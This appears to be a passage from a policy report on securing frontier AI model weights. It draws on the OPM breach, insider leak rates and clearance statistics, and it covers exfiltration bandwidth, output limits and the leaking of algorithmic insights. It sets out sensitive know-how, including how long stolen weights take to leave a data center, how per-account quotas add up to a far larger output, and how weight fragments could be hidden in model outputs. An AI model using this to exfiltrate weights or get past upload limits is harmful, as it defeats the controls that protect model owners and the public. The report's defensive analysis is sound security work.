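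According to a lawsuit by federal employees, OPM's inspector general reported serious weaknesses in the agency's security program every year from 2007 to 2013. In 2014, OPM let the authorizations lapse on 11 of the 21 systems due for renewal, including one that supported about two-thirds of the agency's other systems. The inspector general advised shutting the unauthorized systems down, but OPM kept them running. An appeals court accepted these allegations as true in order to decide whether the case could proceed, so no trial tested them. FindLaw reproduces the opinion as *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*. The network in Manning's brigade also ran without approval.

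Low spending was part of the problem. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, the least of any agency in a table that the House Oversight Committee compiled. The Small Business Administration spent $10 million.

A state was probably behind the breach, but someone with a stolen password and a few weeks could have got in the same way, which is about what RAND expects of an OC2 attacker. The case shows that OPM would have struggled to meet SL2. It can't show how a better-defended system would have held up against the same attackers, because they never had to try very hard to get in. If a lab had kept its weights behind that login, the attackers would very likely have stolen them too, provided nobody noticed such a large file leaving.

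### The replies from OPM and the committee's Democrats

In *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (Cobert, 2016), the agency's acting director disagreed with many aspects of the committee's report and objected that it did not fully reflect OPM's progress. By then OPM required multifactor authentication from everyone who logged in. It had also told the committee that it now limited remote access to government-owned computers and had software to stop data such as Social Security numbers from leaving without authorization. These fixes came faster than those after Manning and Snowden, though OPM should already have had the main one. At the end of 2015, OPM's own inspector general still described an "overall lack of compliance" in its security program.

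The committee's Democrats refused to endorse the report. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Representative Elijah Cummings argued that the report unfairly blamed OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, and paid too little attention to contractors. He wrote that Seymour had deployed the tools that found the intruder, which nobody in the intelligence agencies or anywhere else had detected.

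Part of that dispute concerned CyTech, a security company whose product demonstration at OPM on April 21, 2015 supposedly uncovered the breach. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) puts OPM's discovery five or six days earlier. The Republicans' date of April 15 fits this, so OPM seems to have found the breach first. But OPM hurt its case by returning CyTech's device with all the data deleted while Congress was investigating, and by handing over some key documents only after a subpoena.

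The Democrats' point about contractors is the more useful one for securing AI weights. OPM could have secured its own offices perfectly and still let in someone using KeyPoint's credentials. The attackers also put malware on a KeyPoint web server. Companies that investigate a lab's staff would hold much of the same information about them as the government.

### How a foreign service could use the files

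In 2015, the standard form for a national security position was 127 pages long. According to *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015), it asked about, among other things, ten years of homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, drinking that had caused trouble, and some psychological treatment. Investigators added notes from interviews with relatives, colleagues and neighbors. Some files could also contain tax returns and polygraph results, although Christensen could not tell whether the thieves stole these records.

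For an intelligence service that wants an insider, the files would shorten several stages of the work.

1. It has to find out who has access. The forms give employers and positions, and the stolen personnel records add job assignments and training. Without them, a foreign service would have to piece this together from conference lists, social media and surveillance.
2. It has to choose whom to approach. Most cleared people would refuse or report it. Debts, a hidden drug problem or a sick relative might suggest someone who would not, and reading about these in a file carries none of the risk of asking around.
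3. It needs a believable way to make contact. A message that mentions a real former colleague is more likely to get an answer. Experts consulted after the breach also worried that the data would help hackers write convincing emails with malicious attachments, in which case the target becomes an insider without knowing it.
4. It may want pressure as well as money. The forms name relatives, including those living abroad, whom a hostile government may be able to reach. Evan Lesser, who ran a jobs site for cleared workers, told PBS that blackmailers don't need such records, "but it would sure make the job easier."

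Intruders could also use clearance records to help a new agent get in. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* warned that access to the intelligence agencies' own clearance database could reveal how officials decide cases, making it easier to get an agent cleared. A large enough collection of old investigation files might reveal much the same information.

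Intruders who can copy records may also be able to change them. According to Krebs on Security, a source in the intelligence community wondered why nobody was asking whether the attackers could have granted clearances to people they had already recruited. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence that this had happened, but OPM's logs were too poor for that finding to provide much reassurance.

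### What is known about their use

The best-documented effect of the OPM breach is a precaution taken by the CIA. According to Krebs on Security, the Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the agency had pulled a number of officers out of the US embassy in Beijing. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers were not in OPM's files. Anyone comparing the stolen records with a list of supposed State Department staff at the embassy could have identified CIA officers by their absence from the records.

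The withdrawal shows how seriously the CIA took the threat, but it doesn't show that China had made the comparison. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor ODNI's case study describes a foreign service using the files to recruit or blackmail anyone. If this has happened, both the service and the person would have good reason to keep it secret.

The attribution to China is also not a formal finding. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, named China as the "leading suspect" in June 2015 and said that if the United States had the same chance, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a moment." The committee linked the breaches to two hacking groups that security companies have tied to China, although its chairman would not name a country. China called the speculation neither responsible nor scientific. Indirect evidence suggests espionage rather than crime for profit. Criminals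 tried to sell data they claimed came from OPM, but in the cases the Congressional Research Service described, the data turned out to come from elsewhere.

Whoever has the files can keep using them for a long time. Former CIA director Michael Hayden, quoted in ODNI's case study, called them a treasure trove for China "until the people represented by the information age off." A record of somebody's debts and relatives stays useful for most of a career, and fingerprints can't be replaced, whereas a stolen AI model loses much of its value once better ones appear.

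### A register of people cleared for weights

Classifying AI weights would create a list of everyone cleared to handle them, with an investigation file on each person. This could be a better target than OPM's database was, because a foreign intelligence service would not have to search through millions of files on people such as border guards and clerks. The list would contain perhaps a few dozen people with direct access to the weights, and a larger group who run the buildings, networks and backups.

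Some of this information is already public. AI researchers sign papers and describe their jobs online, so a capable intelligence service could draw up a fair list of a lab's senior staff in an afternoon. Learning which administrator can copy the complete weights file, who works the night shift, and which of them is in financial trouble would be much harder. The register and the files would add those details.

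A separate database is the obvious precaution. The intelligence agencies keep one, called Scattered Castles, and refused to merge it with OPM's for fear of hackers. News reports alleged that some sharing between the two had begun by 2014. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this, but they denied that the breach had affected Scattered Castles. The Beijing case suggests that separation can also expose people. If forty people at an AI lab had no record in the ordinary database and all their colleagues did, an intruder could identify the forty by their missing records.

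A project would be safer if it stored the investigation files separately from the list of who has access to what. A thief who got the files would then have information on many lab employees but wouldn't know which ones had important access. The access list is short enough to keep inside the protected facility. Checking it against a second copy, held by someone who cannot edit the first, would reveal any name an intruder had added. These measures are inexpensive, and a project could put them in place before it cleared its first engineer.

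### The replacement for OPM's systems

After the breach, the President made the Defense Department responsible for building a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). Work began in 2016 and was supposed to finish in 2019, but it is still going on.

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) is the Government Accountability Office's latest account of the project, given to a House subcommittee in February. The government had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems through fiscal year 2024, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which now runs most background investigations, paused development in early 2024 after missing several deadlines. It then abandoned plans for entirely new infrastructure and began modernizing the old systems' code and moving the data to the cloud. It hopes to finish in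 fiscal year 2027 and retire the old infrastructure the year after.

Czyz judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The program had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped, and it had not done an overall analysis of schedule risks. Program officials answered that such methods did not suit their software development, which they plan and review in short cycles. This program has missed its dates repeatedly, even if the officials may be right about software in general, and at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on it slipped between April 2025 and January 2026. GAO still listed its two recommendations on the schedule as open in May 2026.

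Security clearances are delayed too. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. A lab that needed cleared engineers would wait most of a year for some of them. Continuous vetting produced about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal year 2023 and more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, and it still runs on systems that were due to be retired in 2024.

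An assessor would most like to know how secure the investigation systems are, but there is little public evidence. An earlier GAO audit, *Personnel Vetting* (2024), found that DCSA had not fully followed the Defense Department's planning steps for cybersecurity risk, or fully put privacy controls in place, on any of the old or new systems. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted 12. DCSA (2024) responded that the audit assessed cybersecurity processes and risk management. That is a fair description, since incomplete planning does not necessarily leave a system open to intrusion. GAO was examining the technical controls separately, for a report with limited distribution.

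The government decided nine years ago to replace OPM's systems and has since spent several billion dollars on the effort, but some of the old systems are still in use and their replacement is unfinished. An AI project that relied on the national clearance system today would be putting its staff's files in these systems.

### Mythos and the classified systems

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

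Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported a milder version twelve days later. An unnamed US official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, as part of an Anthropic program to find flaws in critical software before attackers do. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, likewise described a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

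These accounts differ on the most important point, which is whether the test broke into systems or only found flaws in them. An attacker who finds a flaw may still fail to gain access or get any data out. Warner was repeating what someone had told him, in passing, at a hearing on another subject, whereas the official was responding to questions about the test. But the official was anonymous and had some reason to make the result sound less embarrassing. The official's milder version is safer to rely on, and even that version is serious.

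Neither man said where the test began. If the testers gave Mythos a connection and an account on the classified network, the result shows what could happen once an attacker has that access, perhaps through a recruited employee or an infected device. The network's separation from the internet could still work well. If Mythos got in from outside, the separation failed, and most of the case for putting weights on a classified network fails too. The first reading seems much more likely for a cooperative test, but that is a guess. Someone with the right clearance could settle the question by asking what access the model started with, which systems the test covered, and whether the model ever reached a protected file.

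More than 100 security experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks," the Associated Press reported. They did not dispute what had happened in the classified test. They had a motive to play down how special Mythos was, because many of them used AI models in their own security work and they wanted the government to lift an order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The order had led Anthropic to switch those models off for every customer.

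If they were right, though, the result is more worrying for classified systems. Anthropic could restrict access to a uniquely dangerous model, but it can't control other companies' models or open-source ones that a foreign service can run on its own machines. RAND drew up its attacker classes in 2024, and a small team with a good model may now be able to do work that used to need a large team.

The weights of Mythos are the sort of file that people propose to classify, and anyone who stole them could use them to search for flaws in the same networks.

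## How often cleared people leak, and what the rate implies for an AI project

This report has so far described about fifteen insiders, and the US government has cleared more than four million people. Estimating the likelihood that AI weights will be stolen requires a rate, measured in thefts per person per year of access. The public figures support only a rough estimate of that rate, but it is enough to show which features of a weights project would change the odds most.

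### Why famous leaks don't add up to a rate

In June 2009, a Top Secret/SCI CIA analysis of North Korea went to just 95 analysts, and a Fox News reporter published some of its findings the same day. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, describes the case. The case alone doesn't show that 95 people are too many to trust with a secret, because the agencies presumably send many reports to lists about that long, and the ones that stay secret get no press coverage. We would need to know how many such reports there are to tell whether this leak was typical or unusual.

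Famous cases also over-represent people who wanted an audience. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage since 1947, and only seven of the 209 people in it by 2015 were leakers. Most of the others dealt with foreign governments and had reason to keep quiet. Marta Velazquez, for example, is much less famous than Snowden, although Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1983 and she went on to work for the State Department and other agencies. The government unsealed her indictment only in 2013.

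Some spies have never been caught, and Herbig writes that there are "undoubtedly" more cases than the public ones. Of the 48 people in the database who began after 1989 and passed information, 34 continued for at least a year and 12 for five years or more. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a State Department analyst and his wife, spied for Cuba for 30 years. A study that stops in 2015 will therefore miss many people who started in 2012, even if the FBI eventually catches them all.

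### The number of cleared people

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information on October 1, 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The other 1.3 million had passed the checks in case their jobs later required access. At the Top Secret level, about 1.4 million people were eligible and 1.25 million had access.

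More recent figures cover slightly different groups. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives 5.4 million people for October 2022, but this includes those eligible for sensitive positions as well as those eligible for classified information. DCSA reported that it continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025. An official quoted in Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) referred to "roughly four million clearance holders" in the program.

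The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* cites an estimate of 3.2 million people with security clearances in 1993 and an official total of 4.9 million in 2012. The government had never made a full count before 2010. According to the federation, the total reached 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.5 million in 2014.

Even the official counts are unreliable. GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete. Nine of the inaccurate ones were off by 50 percent or more. These errors affect the rate much less than the choice of which betrayals to count, which changes it more than thirtyfold. If the true population were 3 million or 6 million instead of 4 million, the rate would change by about a third.

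### Known spies

PERSEREC's database includes people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. It also includes people who defected, died or made a deal before a verdict, if the evidence against them was clear. Some others are included for related crimes, such as exporting controlled military technology. Herbig left Snowden out because no court had tried him.

Sixty-seven of the 209 people began between 1990 and 2015. Twenty-nine of these had no clearance when they started, and many of them either relied on a cleared accomplice or passed on unclassified material. Six of the 29 had previously had access and used what they remembered or had kept. The database does not record the clearance status of one other person. That leaves 37 with a current clearance: 14 with access to SCI, 12 others at Top Secret and 11 at Secret.

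Thirty-seven people in 26 years is about 1.4 a year. If the cleared population averaged 4 million over that time, the rate was about 0.36 per million person-years, where a person-year is one person holding a clearance for one year. Top Secret holders alone account for 26 people, or one a year. Among 1.4 million holders, that is about 0.7 per million person-years, though the Top Secret population in the 1990s may have been different.

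### Suspected leaks

An agency that thinks a leak of classified information broke the law can send the Justice Department a "crimes report," or referral. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the number of referrals for 2009 to 2015 through a freedom of information request, and its *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) adds the figure for 2016. The Justice Department (2019) gave the figures for 2017 and 2018 in a letter. The rest come from *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* by POGO, a watchdog group that sued for the records.

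| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 18 | 37 | 120 | 88 | 71 | 55 |

Leaks averaged 54 a year from 2009 to 2019. With about 4.5 million people cleared, that is 12 leaks per million cleared people per year, more than thirty times the rate for known spies.

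Each referral concerns a suspected leak, so the number of referrals can differ from the number of leakers. The NSA sent two the day after the first article from Snowden's documents appeared in the United States, and one official could account for several in a year. Some leakers may not have worked for the agency that sent the referral. A former CIA official told POGO that colleagues blamed the House Intelligence Committee for many leaks of the agency's intelligence.

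Referral totals also rise and fall with politics. The CIA sent 75 of the 120 referrals in 2017, when its new director had made leaks a priority. Over the previous ten years, it made 93 percent of its referrals in the same year it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 the share fell to 41 percent because the agency was going back through old cases. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, said that more of the referrals in the surge were weak. Much of the jump from 37 to 120 therefore came from a change in reporting. The totals may jump again, because the Pentagon and the Justice Department set up a joint task force in 2026 to find and prosecute leakers, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026).

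Other practices lower the count. A senior Pentagon official told POGO that the military prefers to keep leak investigations inside its own justice system. Agencies also have a reason not to refer a leak, because an investigation can confirm that the story was true.

Convictions would be an even worse measure of leaking. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and that none led to a prosecution. It counts 183 referrals from agencies between 2005 and 2009. Herbig counts 153 for the same period and reports that they led to 26 investigations, 14 suspects and no indictments.

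### The arithmetic for a weights project

Two formulas turn a rate into a risk:

expected thefts = rate per person-year × people with access × years

probability of at least one theft = 1 − e^(−expected thefts)

Here e is about 2.718. The second formula is derived from the chance that no theft happens. A theft on any one day is very unlikely, so the chance of a day without one is just under 1. Multiplying the daily chances together over the whole project gives the chance of no theft at all, e^(−expected thefts), and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one. When the expected number of thefts is small, the two formulas give almost the same answer, so 0.01 expected thefts means a chance of about 1 percent.

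If 1,000 people can reach a project's weights for five years, that is 5,000 person-years of access. The rate for known spies implies 0.0018 expected thefts, or about a 0.18 percent chance of at least one. The rate for leak referrals implies 0.06 expected thefts, or a 5.8 percent chance. A round figure between the two, ten cases a year among 4 million people (2.5 per million person-years), implies a 1.2 percent chance.

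These chances look low, but they exclude undetected cases and are calculated as if the project's staff were no more attractive to a foreign service than anyone else with a clearance. The last two columns multiply the rate by 100 to allow for both. The multiplier and the team sizes of 1,000 and 50 are assumptions.

| Basis for the rate | Per million person-years | 1,000 people | 50 people | 1,000 people, rate × 100 | 50 people, rate × 100 |
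|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spies, any clearance | 0.36 | 0.18% | 0.009% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Known spies, Top Secret | 0.7 | 0.36% | 0.02% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Ten cases a year | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.06% | 71% | 6% |
| Leak referrals | 12 | 5.8% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 26% |

The formula treats thefts as independent, which is not quite right. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruited spies who began after 1989, so one insider can recruit another. For the same expected number of thefts, this clustering somewhat lowers the chance of at least one, because more of the thefts happen together. The effect is much smaller than the uncertainty in the rate.

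### What drives the result

The leak rate is the largest source of uncertainty. It varies more than thirtyfold between the top and bottom rows of the table, and the multiplier could reasonably be 10 or 300 instead of 100. The numbers of people and years are much better known because the project chooses them.

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 divides the expected number of thefts by 20. The chance of at least one theft falls by almost the same factor when it starts low, from 1.2 percent to 0.06 percent, but by less when it starts high. In the row for ten cases a year with the multiplier, it falls from 71 to 6 percent, a factor of about 12, and in the bottom row it falls by a factor of less than four.

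The project gets that benefit only if the other 950 people cannot copy the weights by any route, including backups, administrator accounts and physical access to the servers. The NSA could not say how many privileged users it had when it set out to reduce their number, so an assessor should verify the figure of 50 before using it in the formula.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes thefts fall in proportion to the number of staff. That makes sense for volunteers, since each employee has some small chance of deciding to steal, but less sense for a foreign service that has already decided to get the weights. Suppose the service approaches two employees a year, whatever the size of the team, and each approach has a 5 percent chance of working. Over five years the expected number of recruits is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39 percent, for 1,000 people or for 50. Both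 inputs are invented, but they show how a project could cut its staff by 95 percent and still be much less safe than the table suggests.

A small team would still help against recruiters, who would have fewer people to choose from and less chance of finding one with serious debts or a grudge. The security office could also know everyone on the team by name.

The known cases are somewhat encouraging. Among those who began spying after 1989, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 27. But recruits may be harder to catch. In 1985 Cuban officers trained Velazquez and her friend Ana Montes in secret communications and had them practice for polygraph tests. Montes then spied from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency for years.

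### Why the average cleared person is a poor stand-in

Most people with clearances have little that a foreign intelligence service would pay for, and about 1.3 million of the clearance holders ODNI counted had no access to classified information. Someone who could copy the weights of a leading AI model would be among the most valuable people in the country for such a service to recruit.

In the PERSEREC figures, Top Secret holders were identified as spies at a rate of about 0.7 per million person-years, more than four times the rate of about 0.16 for the roughly 2.6 million people cleared at lower levels. Investigators may watch Top Secret holders more closely and catch more of them, which would explain part of the gap. But the figures also fit the idea that better access brings more temptation and more attention from abroad.

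A foreign service can also recruit someone first and then have them seek a job with classified access. Cuba recruited Kendall Myers and then told him to look for such work. Velazquez recruited Montes while both were students, and Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. An AI project's staff may therefore include people who applied because a foreign service sent them. An average leak rate for four million clerks, soldiers and engineers doesn't capture that risk.

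The units that wrote hacking tools are probably the closest comparison. Nghia Pho took files from the NSA's unit between 2010 and 2015, and Joshua Schulte took them from the CIA's in 2016. If the two units had 5,000 people between them, which is a guess, two thefts in ten years would be 40 per million person-years. That is 16 times the middle rate in the table and about 110 times the rate for known spies. This makes a large multiplier more plausible, but the estimate has the same flaw as one based on famous leaks, because these units are in the comparison only because someone stole from them. Including every secret unit of similar importance that lost nothing would lower the rate, perhaps by a lot.

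Other differences would make weights staff less likely to leak than the average cleared person. Many leakers only tell someone a fact. Donald Sachtleben, an FBI contractor, told a reporter over the phone about a bomb the bureau was examining, and John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, emailed a reporter the name of a covert agent. Both would count as leaks, but nobody can give away a model's weights in conversation. A rate based on leak referrals therefore includes many leaks that have no equivalent for weights.

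A well-paid engineer may also be less tempted by money than a junior soldier. Money was a motive for 28 percent of the spies who began after 1989, down from 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s. But high salaries would not address divided loyalties, which were a motive for 22 percent, and 68 percent of the recent group received no payment. Better vetting might lower the rate further.

People with access to the weights probably each pose a higher risk than the average clearance holder, mainly because capable states would seek them out. Multiplying the middle rate by 10 to 100 seems more believable than leaving it unadjusted, but very little data supports that judgment.

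### Comparing designs and certifying them

The estimate is most useful for comparing two versions of the same project, because the unknown rate is the same in both and cancels out. To include security controls, an assessor can multiply the expected thefts by the share of attempts that would succeed. If limits on copying would stop nine attempts in ten, they reduce expected thefts tenfold, as much as cutting access from 1,000 people to 100. If losing 900 engineers would hurt the project, its managers might prefer the controls. Doing both would reduce expected thefts a hundredfold. The comparison works best for insiders who act alone, since a recruiter may adapt to either change.

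A project cannot use the same numbers to show that it has reached one of RAND's security levels. The table runs from 0.009 percent to 99.8 percent, so a lab seeking approval could pick the row that suited it. The more basic problem is that a security level depends on whether the system would stop an attacker who tries, and the rate only measures how often anyone tries. A lab with 50 trusted employees and no limits on copying would get 0.06 percent in the middle row, but it would fail SL3 because any one of the 50 could leave with the weights.

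A clean record would not establish a project's theft rate either. If 50 people worked on a project for five years and nobody stole anything, a standard statistical rule puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate at 3 thefts per 250 person-years. That is 12,000 per million person-years, a thousand times the highest unadjusted rate in the table. The calculation assumes that the project would have noticed any theft.

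## How weights differ from documents as something to steal

Most of the leaks behind those rates involved documents, so a supporter of classifying AI weights could object, with some justification, that they are the wrong evidence. A contractor can't print a trillion numbers and hide them in a lunch box, as he could a report. Schulte and Martin, however, took large digital files.

### Using weights without reading them

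People have to read a document for it to be useful, which is why the CIA sent its 2009 analysis of North Korea to 95 analysts. A weight file is a very long list of numbers, and engineers can run the model, test it or train it further without looking at them. RAND judged that most uses of weights do not require flexible access to the whole file.

A project can let people use the weights without letting them copy the file. A customer sends a question to a server, which runs the model and returns only the answer. RAND proposed similar interfaces for researchers. Someone who wanted to train the model further could send in data and corrections and receive the results of the calculations, while the weights stayed on the server. The security team would have to examine each interface closely, because someone could copy the whole file by repeatedly running a program that returns one weight at a time.

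This would not have worked for the report that Winner printed, because any useful answer about its contents would have given away the secret.

The file is also too large to memorize or write down. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, so even a reduced 500-gigabyte copy would fill more than 160 million pages. Laatsch needed most of an hour to copy many of his documents by hand.

A thief also needs a substantial part of the file. Someone who has copied 1 percent of a weight file may have nothing useful, whereas the secrecy of the one report Winner leaked was lost as soon as it reached a newsroom. RAND was unsure whether so small a share of the weights needed protecting, but it warned that a quarter of the file might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist partly of separate networks, called experts, that handle different inputs. An owner who notices the copying early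 enough can still stop the thief from getting a useful share.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters (roughly, its weights) at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days over a connection capped at 1 megabit per second.

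A trillion parameters is a realistic size. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

But a thief could manage with less than 2 terabytes. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which cuts this file to 500 gigabytes. The table also includes a quarter of that copy, to match RAND's warning. The last two columns use limits that RAND suggested. One caps a protected site's total output at 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 100 gigabytes here. The other allows 400 kilobytes an hour from a server where researchers run their own code.

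| Copy | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second | 100 gigabytes a year | 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years | 570 years |
| 4-bit copy, 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 46 days | 5 years | 143 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months | 36 years |

A connection capped at one megabit per second can send out almost 4 terabytes in a year, about 40 times what RAND's site-wide limit allows, even though it would be very slow for an office. The CIA took 321 days to learn of Schulte's theft. With that much time and nobody checking the outgoing traffic, a thief could take the full file through a 1-megabit cap with months to spare.

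RAND advised setting limits as though the file were at most a tenth of its actual size, to allow for smaller copies. Assuming a tenth lowers the yearly limit in the table from 100 gigabytes to 10.

Another of RAND's example limits allows more output than it appears to. Approved researchers could each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 4-bit copy. But the 50 accounts together could send out 600 gigabytes a year, far more than RAND's example of a total limit for the same kind of server, which was 1 percent of the file. An intruder who took over the system that manages the quotas could have the 4-bit copy in ten months. An assessor should therefore ask what the limit is across all accounts and what enforces it.

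### Limiting what leaves the data center

An output limit caps how much data can leave a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. This holds for both a foreign hacker with an unknown software flaw and an administrator with every password, provided that neither can tamper with the limit. Output limits do very little to protect documents, because even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let out more than 130 pages of plain text in that hour.

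A commercial model, however, has to send answers to its customers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights among them. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the answers may add up to less data than one would expect, because much of the text that a model processes comes from users and never needs to go back out. Its guess is that a company's best model might generate very roughly as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, since a company that used the model far more than that would probably do better to spend the money on training a better one.

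The company could also compress the answers. It would keep copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, both inside and outside the protected data center. Both copies make the same predictions about the next token, so the inner data center needs to send only corrections where the strong model chose a different token. Redwood's author thought it plausible that this could shrink text a hundredfold, to about a tenth of a bit per token. A trillion tokens would then take up 12.5 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of a 2-terabyte file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable models would only answer short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model would write the full text for the customer.

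A popular model could use up this margin quickly. If 100 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the model would generate 36.5 trillion tokens a year. Even after hundredfold compression, that is about 456 gigabytes, nearly enough to smuggle out a whole 4-bit copy. A thief could probably use only part of this traffic before customers noticed odd answers, so the limit would still hinder theft but would no longer guarantee to prevent it. Output limits therefore suit a model that serves a few hundred government analysts much better than one that serves the public.

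Opinions on output limits vary. Redwood's author, who is not a security expert, gave them a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense. In a heated debate among RAND's experts, some called output limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Anthropic already uses them, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Better methods of compressing weights would make any limit weaker, though *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the most effective defenses.

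An intruder might also leave the weights where they are and secretly run the model inside the data center. Redwood Research considered this less harmful than a full theft, since the owner could eventually discover and stop it, but still a potentially huge problem.

### What makes weights worse to lose

Network limits do not stop an insider from carrying weights out on a pocket-sized drive. Such drives hold several terabytes, and one that writes at 1 gigabyte per second could copy the full 2-terabyte file in about 33 minutes. The lessons about removable media from the Manning, Snowden and Schulte leaks therefore apply directly to weights, and an exit search that would find a folder of papers may miss the drive.

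Weights also have to be running to be useful. The government can lock a war plan in a safe until it needs it, but an AI company has to load its weights onto servers that answer customers over the internet continuously. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Interfaces that hide the weights suit customers better than they suit researchers. RAND acknowledged that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give users the whole file. It suggested that people who need such access could work on isolated computers in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. A SCIF would work well for this. But RAND thought it might become harder over time to be sure that nobody was carrying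 digital equipment, and the isolated room costs more and is difficult to expand.

Anyone who steals one complete copy of the weights also gets everything the model can do. By contrast, the press had published only a tiny fraction of what Snowden was thought to have taken by 2016, so much of the harm depended on who else had the documents. A thief could also pass the weights on very easily, for example through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that the French company Mistral deliberately released one model that way.

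A stolen model probably loses most of its commercial value within a year or two. But a model that is good at finding software flaws could do harm for longer, because many organizations run old software.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

A lab could protect its weight file perfectly and still lose the knowledge that produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years of progress would need about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance.

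Some insights are harder to leak because they are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a compact idea. Experts at the researchers' workshop said that an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND had already observed in 2024 that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out in their head, and that many more people need to know the architecture than need the weights.

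Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six are additions to RAND's work on weights, including getting secrets from former employees, drawing them out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted were most concerned about human routes like these.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to act on it. The insight may also suddenly lose its value if somebody else has the same idea. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication could have improved any language model they were able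 to train.

The document leaks are a close analogy for stealing a training technique, because the same methods would work. Teixeira began by rewriting paragraphs, Laatsch took notes by hand, and Sachtleben told a reporter over the phone about a bomb.

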